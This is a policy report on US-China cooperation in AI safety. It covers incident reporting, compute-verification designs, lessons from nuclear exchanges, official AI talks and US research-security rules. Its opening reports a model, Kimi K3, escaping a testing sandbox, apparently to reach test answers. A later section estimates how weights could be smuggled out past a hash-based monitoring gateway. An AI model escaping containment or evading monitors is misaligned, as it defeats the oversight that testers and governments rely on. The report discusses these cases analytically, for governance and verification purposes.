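Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, which can be incomplete or wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs one with AI-written summaries. One entry, OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), names the model and its developer, describes the escape and notes that it caused no direct harm. It also places the tests in the UK, although the tester was an American company using British software. A second entry, OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch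 Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), groups Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in one sentence about attacks on Hugging Face and others, so a reader could easily conclude that Kimi K3 had attacked someone.

The cause is disputed. Frontier Security had used the default environment in Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, and said it contained a flaw. The institute called the company's account inaccurate and irresponsible, and pointed out that users have to configure the software for their own needs. 凤凰网's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports the dispute and openly groups the Moonshot case with the American ones.

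A report from the people involved could settle some of these points. It would need to separate what happened from the reporter's explanation of why. Some of its contents would be much riskier to share than others:

| Information | Why another country would want it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model, developer and date | To see whether its own companies use the model | Very little |
| What the model did, and what it was supposed to do | To look for the same behaviour in its own models | An ability that rivals didn't know the model had |
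| Who was affected, and whether the incident is over | To warn victims and limit the damage | Organisations that are still vulnerable |
| General type of cause, such as a badly configured test | To check its own test environments | Very little |
| The exact flaw | To fix the same flaw | A way into any system that still has it |
| Full record of the model's actions | To check the report and study the behaviour | Instructions for repeating the attack |
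| How the developer noticed | To improve its own monitoring | What the monitoring would miss |

The first four rows are enough for a useful early warning, as long as the report doesn't name victims who are still exposed. The report can leave out the exact flaw until the people responsible for the software have fixed it. If both countries use the software, they should receive the fix at the same time.

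An incident report may also reach the other side's military or intelligence agencies. Asia Society lists eight Chinese official bodies with a stake in AI safety talks, including the PLA and the Ministry of State Security, and finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. An American official who uses the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 should therefore assume that the PLA may see the message. Chinese officials will assume the same about American intelligence agencies. Both sides can still send short warnings under these assumptions.

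The sender of an incident report might also lie or leave something out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that data centres could keep tamper-resistant records of their work, which a company could later use to back up its account of an incident. Keeping such records requires verification technology.

### Checking a claim about computing power

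Suppose two governments agree that any training run above 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations) needs extra safety tests. A company states that it used half that amount. The total is easy to estimate:

*operations* = *chips* × *average speed* × *time*

If the company used 50,000 chips that each averaged 400 trillion operations a second, it would reach 10²⁶ after five million seconds, or 58 days. It says the run took 29 days. Baker and colleagues describe how an inspector might check such a claim without seeing the model:

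1. The company keeps its code, its data and copies of the model that it saved during training. It gives the inspector a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector can't work backwards from the hash to the contents.
2. The inspector picks stretches of the training run at random. The company loads the real files into a separate "trusted cluster" of computers, which repeats each stretch and checks that it ends with roughly the same model as before.
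3. The cluster calculates how many operations the declared work required.
4. Sensors record how much electricity the company's chips used, and the inspector compares this with what the declared work should have needed.

Both sides guard the trusted cluster. The inspector supplies the computers and makes sure nobody tampers with them. The company controls what leaves the building, so the inspector can take away the agreed result but not the files.

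The random checks are effective if the company can't predict them. If it had falsified 1% of the stretches, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one falsified stretch. But a company might be able to fake records that pass when the cluster repeats them, and researchers are still working on ways to catch this.

The electricity readings can reveal work that the company never declared. Suppose each chip uses 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle. The chips would use 20 megawatts on average if they were busy for only 29 of the 58 days, and 35 if they were busy throughout. The company would have to explain the difference, perhaps by declaring that it had used the chips to serve customers.

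| Check | What the inspector sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Hashes, number of chips, claimed operations | Code, data and the model |
| Repeated stretches | Whether the results match | Code, data and the model |
| Electricity | Power readings, or only whether they add up | What the chips were calculating, if the readings are coarse enough |

This method can't find a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a country could also split a large run between several smaller sites, or blur the difference between training a model and using one. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, a fixed limit will catch fewer dangerous models.

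More fundamentally, inspectors can measure computing power but not danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently. A successful AI inspection would confirm how much computing power a company had used, but not whether the PLA later put the model in a drone. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* expects severe political obstacles to any detailed checks on AI in weapons.

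### How verification research could help a military

Bucknall and colleagues rated verification as one of the less risky areas for cooperation, but some of the work requires sensitive knowledge.

The biggest worry is verification built into AI chips, rather than done with outside sensors, so that each chip signs a record of what it has done. To trust those records, both sides would need to know a great deal about the chip's design and manufacture. A Chinese partner could learn about hardware that the United States restricts. It could also learn ways to defeat the hardware's security, which would be useful for stealing models from American data centres. Baker and colleagues show that such defences can be weak. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security device that had a high security certification.

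Joint work on security features in the newest chips is therefore probably the riskiest kind of verification research. Work on sensors outside the chip is safer, because engineers can design them without knowing everything about it.

**Access to data centres** is a problem because an inspector who comes to count chips may also notice the locks, cameras and network equipment. Nuclear inspectors have worked under similar conditions for decades, with host-country staff accompanying them everywhere. Escorts can limit what inspectors examine, but they can't stop inspectors from remembering what they see.

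Hidden flaws in a jointly designed device could help a country spy as well as cheat on an agreement. For example, a power sensor that could also transmit data would be very useful for spying if it were installed beside thousands of a rival's best chips.

### Open designs and limited sensors

One remedy is to develop the whole system in public. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open-source designs that are the same for everyone and that both sides have examined. Bucknall and colleagues add that the partners could pay outsiders who find flaws. The PLA could read the designs too, but it would learn little of military value from a plan for a power meter.

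An open design doesn't guarantee that the factory followed it. Each side would also need to watch the devices being made, scan them, and take a random sample apart.

The other remedy is to restrict what a sensor can record. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let each other fly observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Partners could set similar limits on sensors in data centres. A sensor on each chip that took thousands of readings a second might reveal details of the program being run. An hourly average for a whole rack of computers would reveal much less, but would also make it easier to hide a small amount of undeclared work.

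*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) combines both ideas. It proposes a gateway that all data entering or leaving a data centre must pass through. The gateway hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the inspector. If the inspector later questions a hash, the company must supply the original data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector.

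Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A simple optical part splits the light in the cable, so the company receives a copy of everything that goes to the inspector and can confirm that it contains only hashes. The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic where someone could hide a message. If one side chose those numbers, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides create them together. Each commits to a string of ones and zeros before seeing the other's. They then combine the strings by writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101, which neither side could have arranged in advance.

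The design still has a large weakness. A model's answers can vary slightly for innocent technical reasons, and a cheating company could hide data in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a company could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data centre with 200,000 chips in under three days. It could smuggle out much less if its software always gave exactly the same answer to the same input. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for a very large model, so Chinese engineers are already helping to solve the problem.

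### What is ready, and what isn't

Researchers made progress on verification in 2025 and 2026, mostly on paper and in small experiments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The technical tools are less ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around chip-based and sensor-based checks until much more research is done, and Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet built their gateway.

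Mathematical proofs have improved quickly. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. But producing a full proof for one answer from a model with billions of parameters can take hundreds of seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds. It checks a small random sample of the calculation instead of proving all of it, so it offers statistical evidence rather than certainty. It also covers only the use of a finished model. Checking training is harder, as Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, but countries would need to do it if they wanted to permit some training and limit the rest.

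Chinese researchers are publishing in this field too. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), engineers at Shenzhen University measured six systems for producing proofs and examined how special hardware could speed them up. They found that only three of 20 representative hardware designs had been tried on AI. A foreign partner working with them on such proofs would probably add little to what the PLA could learn from Chinese papers.

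Some of the work is already joint. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group of Chinese and Western authors, sets out three approaches, based on human oversight, mathematical proofs and monitored infrastructure. It also discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. The group wrote the paper without opening a data centre or sharing a chip design.

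Building a small version of the gateway would be a sensible next step. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration would need only one server to run a model, a gateway and a second server to check the results, and would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. American and Chinese teams could each build one from the same public design, using an open-weight model and ordinary chips, then exchange devices and try to cheat. The PLA would gain very little, since military networks already use the main components.

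## Has technical cooperation between rivals built trust?

Technical cooperation has sometimes built trust between rivals, mainly when it let them check something for themselves and their governments kept supporting it. American and Soviet scientists did this with nuclear tests in 1988. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories made progress in the 1990s, then lost most of their contacts after allegations of espionage. AI contacts between the United States and China have so far led to statements and plans, but not to any clear change in what either country does.

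### How to recognise trust

A country trusts a rival if it is willing to rely on it even when the rival could cheat. Trust is hard to observe directly, but it should have visible effects. Each side should know more about how the other works. In a crisis, officials should know whom to call on the other side and get an answer. At least one side should do something it wouldn't otherwise have done, such as admitting an inspector.

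Statements are weak evidence of trust, because an insincere rival can sign them too. A standard rule of probability shows how much an action should change an observer's mind:

*new odds of sincerity* = *old odds* × (*chance a sincere rival would do this* / *chance an insincere rival would*)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is sincere. If a sincere rival would sign a vague statement 95% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time, a signature raises the observer's estimate only to 51%. If a sincere rival would let foreign instruments into a nuclear test site 60% of the time and an insincere one 10% of the time, letting them in raises the estimate to 86%.

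| | Better knowledge | Contacts in a crisis | Changed behaviour | Publicly known leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing nuclear locks to the Soviet Union, 1960s | A little | Not tested | Possibly | None |
| US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| US-China laboratory exchanges, 1994–99 | Yes | Broke down | Yes, at civilian sites | Insight into how American laboratories work |
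| US-China AI contacts since 2023 | Some | Not tested | Not clearly | None |

### Sharing the idea of a lock

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. The United States began fitting simple versions in the early 1960s. It wanted the Soviet Union to do the same, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech.

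The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) to explain why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals and not others. He argues that the decision depended on the technology as well as the politics. A Soviet engineer who heard the general idea of an early lock could design one without further help. Later safety systems are more complex. To share them, experts have to pass on practical skills and may have to discuss how their weapons work, so experts on both sides need to know and trust each other first.

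Hearing about American locks for nuclear weapons wouldn't have helped the Soviets build a more powerful bomb. The Soviets developed their own locks, but outsiders can't tell how much the American description helped them do so.

China asked for similar help in the early 1980s, when Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited its test site at Lop Nur. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that American officials refused because they thought the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. That argument looks weak for China because the treaty counts it as a nuclear-weapon state. It was stronger for Pakistan, which does not have that status. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had helped Pakistan guard its weapons but withheld the locks, and that Pakistani officials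 feared American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch".

RAND concludes that a lack of earlier contact between experts impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. This only partly explains the Chinese case, because Chinese physicists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, and by 1994 its staff knew several of China's leading weapons scientists. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the laboratory from 1986 to 1997, wanted to work with them on weapons safety, but officials in Washington decided against it.

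Hecker and his colleagues suspected in 1994 that China's weapons lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. They also thought Russia might already have helped China with locks. If they were right on both counts, Washington's refusal did not keep the technology from China, and Washington missed a chance to make Chinese weapons safer.

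### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US didn't ratify the treaty for years, partly because some officials suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit. Much of the dispute was about geology. Seismologists can estimate an explosion's size from the tremor it causes, using a formula such as

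*magnitude* = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(*yield in kilotons*)

where *a* depends on the site. It is lower in Nevada than at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, because the ground beneath Nevada absorbs more of the signal. If the difference is 0.4, an analyst who used the Nevada value would mistake a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test for one of about 510 kilotons.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada in August 1988 and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan a month later. The American method used a cable buried near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how quickly the cable got shorter. The visitors could work out the yield from this rate without learning how the bomb worked.

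The experiment showed all three signs of trust. Each side saw how the other ran its tests. They agreed on new inspection rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Scientists also had contacts to build on when the Soviet Union collapsed. Hecker first visited Russia's weapons laboratories in 1992, and his visit began a programme that helped Russia protect its nuclear material during the turmoil.

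It is harder to say how much trust the experiment created. The two governments had already agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, so the experiment may have been as much a result of better relations as a cause. Any trust it created also didn't stop Washington and Moscow from letting New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, expire in 2026.

### The US-China laboratory exchanges

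Hecker hoped to create a similar programme with China. In October 1994 he led a small team to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. The Americans learned far more about the academy than China had ever shown them. Their hosts still kept important secrets. The academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week, and Hecker didn't find out until later.

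Because the academy had as direct a path to the military as any partner could have, the State Department limited the early work to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from several agencies reviewed the laboratories' plans. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998, scientists spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine different technologies into one system for guarding nuclear material.

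The best evidence of changed behaviour comes from China's civilian nuclear sites. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had completed long visits to American laboratories under an earlier programme. They then laid the foundations of China's system for tracking nuclear material. After the exchanges ended, civilian agencies from both countries kept cooperating, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material.

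Hecker is less consistent about the military sites. He writes that Americans aren't sure how much the weapons complex adopted, but also that the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The first statement is easier to defend, because the Americans lost direct contact with the weapons complex in 1999. Hecker knows the exchanges well because he helped create them, but that also means he isn't a neutral witness.

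### What did China learn?

The exchanges ended because Representative Christopher Cox's committee, which was investigating American help with Chinese rockets, extended its work to the nuclear laboratories in October 1998. A Chinese informant had approached the CIA in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons.

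Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of spying for China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but a judge held him in solitary confinement until he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge then released him with an apology. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

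A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reported to the director of central intelligence in 1999 that China had obtained classified American nuclear weapons information through espionage, and that this had probably accelerated some of its later work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. It found no sign that the stolen information had yet improved China's deployed forces. It also noted that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable.

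The joint projects can't have been the source of the W-88 information, because the informant came forward before the first workshop. Some of that information could have come from earlier visits or from somewhere else.

Hecker thinks Chinese scientists were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets. China's weapons academy later invested heavily in basic science and computer simulation, much as the American laboratories had. By the end of 2021 its graduate school had 1,266 students. An opponent of such exchanges could fairly call this a military benefit. But much of the American approach was public, and many Chinese scientists had trained at American universities, so the exchanges probably added little.

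The exchanges failed most clearly at keeping contacts open during a crisis. China cut off contact with the American nuclear laboratories after the Cox report. When Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004, a Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and the Obama administration didn't send such a letter either. Meanwhile, China's weapons academy kept working with Russia's weapons laboratories, mainly on science relevant to nuclear weapons.

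### Where the comparison with AI fails

A stolen warhead design is of little use without plutonium, factories and test data. China has carried out only 45 or 46 nuclear tests to the United States' 1,054, and Hecker thinks this shortage of tests still limits its warheads. But someone who steals an AI model can copy it perfectly and run it as soon as they have enough chips. A mistake in an AI exchange could therefore help a rival much sooner than a mistake in a nuclear exchange.

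The two governments also controlled their nuclear laboratories, whereas private companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI. Officials can agree to share a safety technique but be unable to make a company explain it. But companies and universities may find it easier to keep talking when governments stop. After 1999, China's weapons scientists kept meeting American academics while avoiding the government laboratories.

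Nuclear safety was also fairly easy to separate from nuclear capability. A better alarm on a plutonium store doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but some methods that make an AI model safer also make it more useful. Unlike the scientists in 1988, who could measure the number their governments were arguing about, AI inspectors can't measure danger.

### Dialogues between scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known unofficial talks on the subject. Leading scientists have taken part, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. The first meeting was near Oxford in October 2023, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

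These meetings showed that senior scientists on both sides could agree on what to worry about. It isn't clear that the meetings changed anyone's behaviour. Several Chinese developers have since signed safety commitments, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has built tests for extreme risks. But as models improved, companies and laboratories elsewhere did the same, so the meetings may have had little influence on these steps.

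Unofficial nuclear talks have a longer record. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020 on problems such as terrorism with radioactive material. Most of the Chinese analysts came from an institute that also models nuclear warheads. That made them risky partners for many subjects, but knowing how to respond to a terrorist attack would do little to help anyone improve a warhead.

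In 2004 Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him that nuclear terrorism wasn't a problem in China. After several visits and workshops, he says, they accepted that China had to do more about it before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. China then secured more of its sites, although the approaching Games would have been a strong reason to do so anyway.

Broader discussions seem to have achieved less. Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of "track 1.5" nuclear talks, which bring together officials and outside experts. Roberts found that the talks had improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrines and terms, but had not produced sustained policy change or greatly reduced mistrust. This suggests that AI experts should discuss a specific problem, such as models escaping from test environments, rather than mainly seek agreement on general principles.

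Unofficial talks can at least continue when official ones stop. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, says competition between the two countries has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Its experts still met Chinese counterparts in July 2026, at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### Official talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no second round before President Biden left office.

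That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, so only China's agreement was new. But neither leader was likely to want a machine to make that decision, and the statement gave neither country a way to check the other's systems. It also did not rule out AI influencing the decision, for example through an AI-generated warning to a president that an attack was under way.

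Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China's commerce ministry described a session during trade negotiations in September as the first AI dialogue under that process, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that after a summit in Washington later that month, the two countries announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next round in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

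It is unclear whether the November round took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due on 17 November. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), a notice for a discussion six days later, mentions no results. No outcome seems to have become public by early December.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go much further than the 2024 statement, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

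The incident channel could provide better evidence of trust than any of these statements, because one side would have to admit a problem and the other would have to decide whether to believe it. But according to EconoTimes, public statements as of 17 November didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The two governments use different names for the channel's subject. The American summary of the September summit referred to "super intelligence", and Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesperson accepting the difference. The people who staff the channel will still need to know which incidents to report. If an ordinary AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the incident might count under one term but not the other.

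A channel also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The two governments could start by sending each other unannounced test messages and timing the replies, which would disclose almost nothing useful to the PLA.

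Politics could still end the talks, as it ended the laboratory exchanges. The first AI session of 2026 was part of trade negotiations, so a tariff dispute might interrupt the next one. China also treats AI talks as part of the wider relationship. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman links the talks to building "strategic stability" with the United States.

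### Are the talks mainly a way to gather information?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that the talks will achieve much. Even the German Marshall Fund, which supports them, says that recent engagement between the two countries has yielded "little other than frustration". Nothing published since shows that the 2026 talks have changed how either country develops or tests AI.

Some supporters value the talks as a source of intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, who said that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going". She added that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities and exploit them. Chinese officials who read these remarks would have reason to share less in later talks.

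American nuclear scientists gathered information too. Agnew took rocks home from his visit to Lop Nur so that Los Alamos could analyse the site's geology, which affects how large a Chinese test looks on a seismograph. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis. Their hosts knew that only the other two were weapons scientists, but still gave the group extraordinary access.

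Gathering information can therefore be compatible with building trust, as long as both sides expect it and benefit from it. Hecker's discussions of North Korea with his Chinese colleagues are an example. He had visited the country's nuclear sites, and they could compare its progress with China's early programme. By sharing what they knew, they helped both governments judge North Korea's abilities. Hecker briefed every American administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on his findings, but he says they had little effect on policy.

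## What do the rules allow, and which safeguards address the risk?

American export law lets researchers publish joint papers with almost any Chinese partner, but the agencies that fund American research increasingly forbid such work. Whether a project is allowed therefore depends more on its funder and partner than on how much it could help the PLA. Careful design can make many low-risk projects safer, but no current safeguard would make it sensible to test an unreleased model's hacking ability with a Chinese institution.

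### Export controls and published research

US export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. An American may need a licence from the Commerce Department to send a controlled item to China, or to share controlled knowledge with a Chinese colleague in an American laboratory. If the recipient is on the Entity List, the sender usually needs a licence for almost any American item, including ones that other Chinese buyers can get without one.

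The rules mostly exempt research that scientists intend to publish. Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's current guide to reviewing research proposals, uses a 1985 definition of fundamental research as basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Export law contains a similar definition. 胡 (2026) argues in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, that because of this exemption the Entity List doesn't stop Americans from writing papers with the organisations on it.

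The exemption covers what a project produces, but not everything the partners put into it. An American could publish a study of an open-weight model with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the list, but would need a licence to send the academy an advanced chip or an unpublished model. Partners who agree to keep their results secret as a precaution can also lose the exemption, which can bring the project back under export control.

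Universities usually ask their researchers to check a partner's identity, possible military links and presence on sanctions lists. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks cover the details of a particular technology. Even if a partner passes all of them, a researcher could still teach that partner a new way to make a model perform better in a cyber test.

### Conditions on Pentagon money

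The Pentagon is much stricter. In the 2025 defence act, Congress barred it from funding universities' fundamental research with institutions on the Section 1286 list, according to AAU, an association of American research universities. CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, reports that 88 of the 130 institutions now on the list are Chinese. A senior official can waive the ban for an individual grant if doing so serves national security.

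A Pentagon memo then added more conditions. The House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026) dates it to 9 December 2025, while the Pentagon's guide gives 7 January 2026. Its main changes, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, are a ban on research awards to companies on the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, a shared store of risk reviews, automated vetting where practicable, and more annual spot checks of grants. In June 2026 the Pentagon expanded the 1260H list to 188 companies and added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*.

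In March 2026 the Pentagon also widened its reviews of research proposals. Its reviewers now check researchers against 13 government lists instead of four, according to *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. However, they now look back five years instead of ten.

Suppose a computer scientist wrote a paper with someone at Beihang University in 2024. She can still get a Pentagon grant in 2026, because co-authorship alone isn't a reason to reject a proposal. But the Pentagon will expect her university to take steps to reduce the risk, and she needs a waiver to propose a new project with Beihang. Hogan Lovells says the scrutiny of co-authors is a real challenge for universities, since some papers have many foreign authors who contributed very little.

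Two Pentagon definitions leave gaps that matter for AI. The definition of "affiliation" with a foreign institution excludes undergraduates and graduate students, although training may be the most valuable thing a military gets from joint research. The Pentagon also won't fund research that uses equipment from a listed organisation, but its guide doesn't make clear whether a downloaded model counts as equipment. A team that wants Pentagon money to study Alibaba's open-weight models should ask whether they count before it starts.

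The Pentagon has begun to enforce these conditions. In August 2026 it ordered 30 universities to review their ties with listed institutions by the end of the month or risk losing federal research money. An unnamed official said they included Harvard and MIT (Hollingsworth 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without offering evidence. She also feared that the government would hold universities liable for partnerships that predated the list.

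By October all 30 universities had complied, taking more than 80 actions to end relationships. Some actions were precautionary and involved organisations that weren't on the Section 1286 list, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). The published results don't show how many relationships were risky.

### The National Science Foundation's ban

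The National Science Foundation (NSF) matters more for most AI safety researchers because it funds a lot of civilian computer science. On 8 July 2026, it announced in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that grant holders would no longer be able to use its money for research with organisations on certain government lists. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, describes this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

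Senior researchers on an NSF grant would also be unable to hold posts at listed organisations or accept research support from them. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations With Certain Foreign Entities* explains that the researchers and their university would have to certify compliance. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warns that a wrong certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover damages from people who knowingly make false claims for its money.

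NSF planned to apply the policy from 1 October 2026, but over the summer it still hadn't defined "collaboration". The University of Kentucky told its researchers that NSF seemed to be taking a broad view that might include co-authorship. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), citing the journal Science, reported that nobody knew whether an open conversation at a conference would count. It is unclear from public accounts whether the ban took effect on schedule, so NSF-funded researchers need to check the current award terms before starting a project.

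Neither Tsinghua nor Peking University was on the lists under its own name in mid-July, so it seems too strong to call the policy a ban on work with nearly all Chinese research institutions, as Science did in a passage quoted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026). But the lists can change quickly. Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan weren't listed in mid-July either, and the Pentagon added both on 23 July.

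The White House budget office has proposed going further by barring federally funded work with all organisations in China, including Tsinghua, and in other "countries of concern".

The lists originally had other purposes. UCSF reminds its researchers that officials created them under different laws and that each carries different legal restrictions. The Entity List, for example, regulates exports, but under NSF's policy it would also determine whom a scientist may work with. This is one of the main complaints in the Science and Technology Daily commentary.

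### Which bills have passed?

Congress has so far restricted Pentagon research money but hasn't passed a ban covering the whole government.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Section 215 of the 2026 defence act | Extends the Pentagon's funding ban for Section 1286 institutions by a year, with waivers | Became law in December 2025 |
| SAFE Research Act | Bars federal research awards to people who are affiliated with "hostile foreign entities" or work with someone who is | Passed the House in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the final defence act |
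| US Research Protection Act | Tightens existing restrictions on foreign-sponsored academic programmes | Passed the House in March 2025 |
| SIRA Act | Bars the use of any federal research award for work with listed organisations or people associated with them | Introduced in May 2026, and not passed by 19 October |

The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025) confirms that the SAFE Research Act was not in the law President Trump signed. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that negotiators dropped two more proposals. One would have stopped universities with Pentagon research money from signing contracts with certain foreign organisations, and the other would have restricted the scientists who lead Pentagon projects for three years. The US Research Protection Act is narrower, and Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Padilla Bill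 to Safeguard U.S. Research Against Foreign Adversaries Passes House* (2025) shows that it had sponsors from both parties.

The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (SIRA Act; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would reach furthest into ordinary research. Its definition of "research collaboration" includes co-authorship, sharing data or software, and jointly supervising students. An agency head could waive the ban if a project was essential for a clearly defined purpose and couldn't reasonably go ahead without the partner. A tool for verifying an AI agreement might qualify, since both countries would have to trust it. The agency would have to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days.

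On 19 October, the House Select Committee on China was still urging Congress to pass the bill (*Moolenaar*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. They could also try to attach it to the 2027 defence act, as they did with the SAFE Research Act. By mid-October, the full House had passed a version of the defence act, but in the Senate only a committee had (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

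### Britain and the European Union

Britain relies more on checking individuals and projects. Chinese citizens generally need a security certificate before they can get a visa for postgraduate study or research in sensitive fields. A government advice team, set up in 2021, helps universities judge particular partnerships. Officials can therefore consider the student as well as the institution, but they have to predict what someone will do years later.

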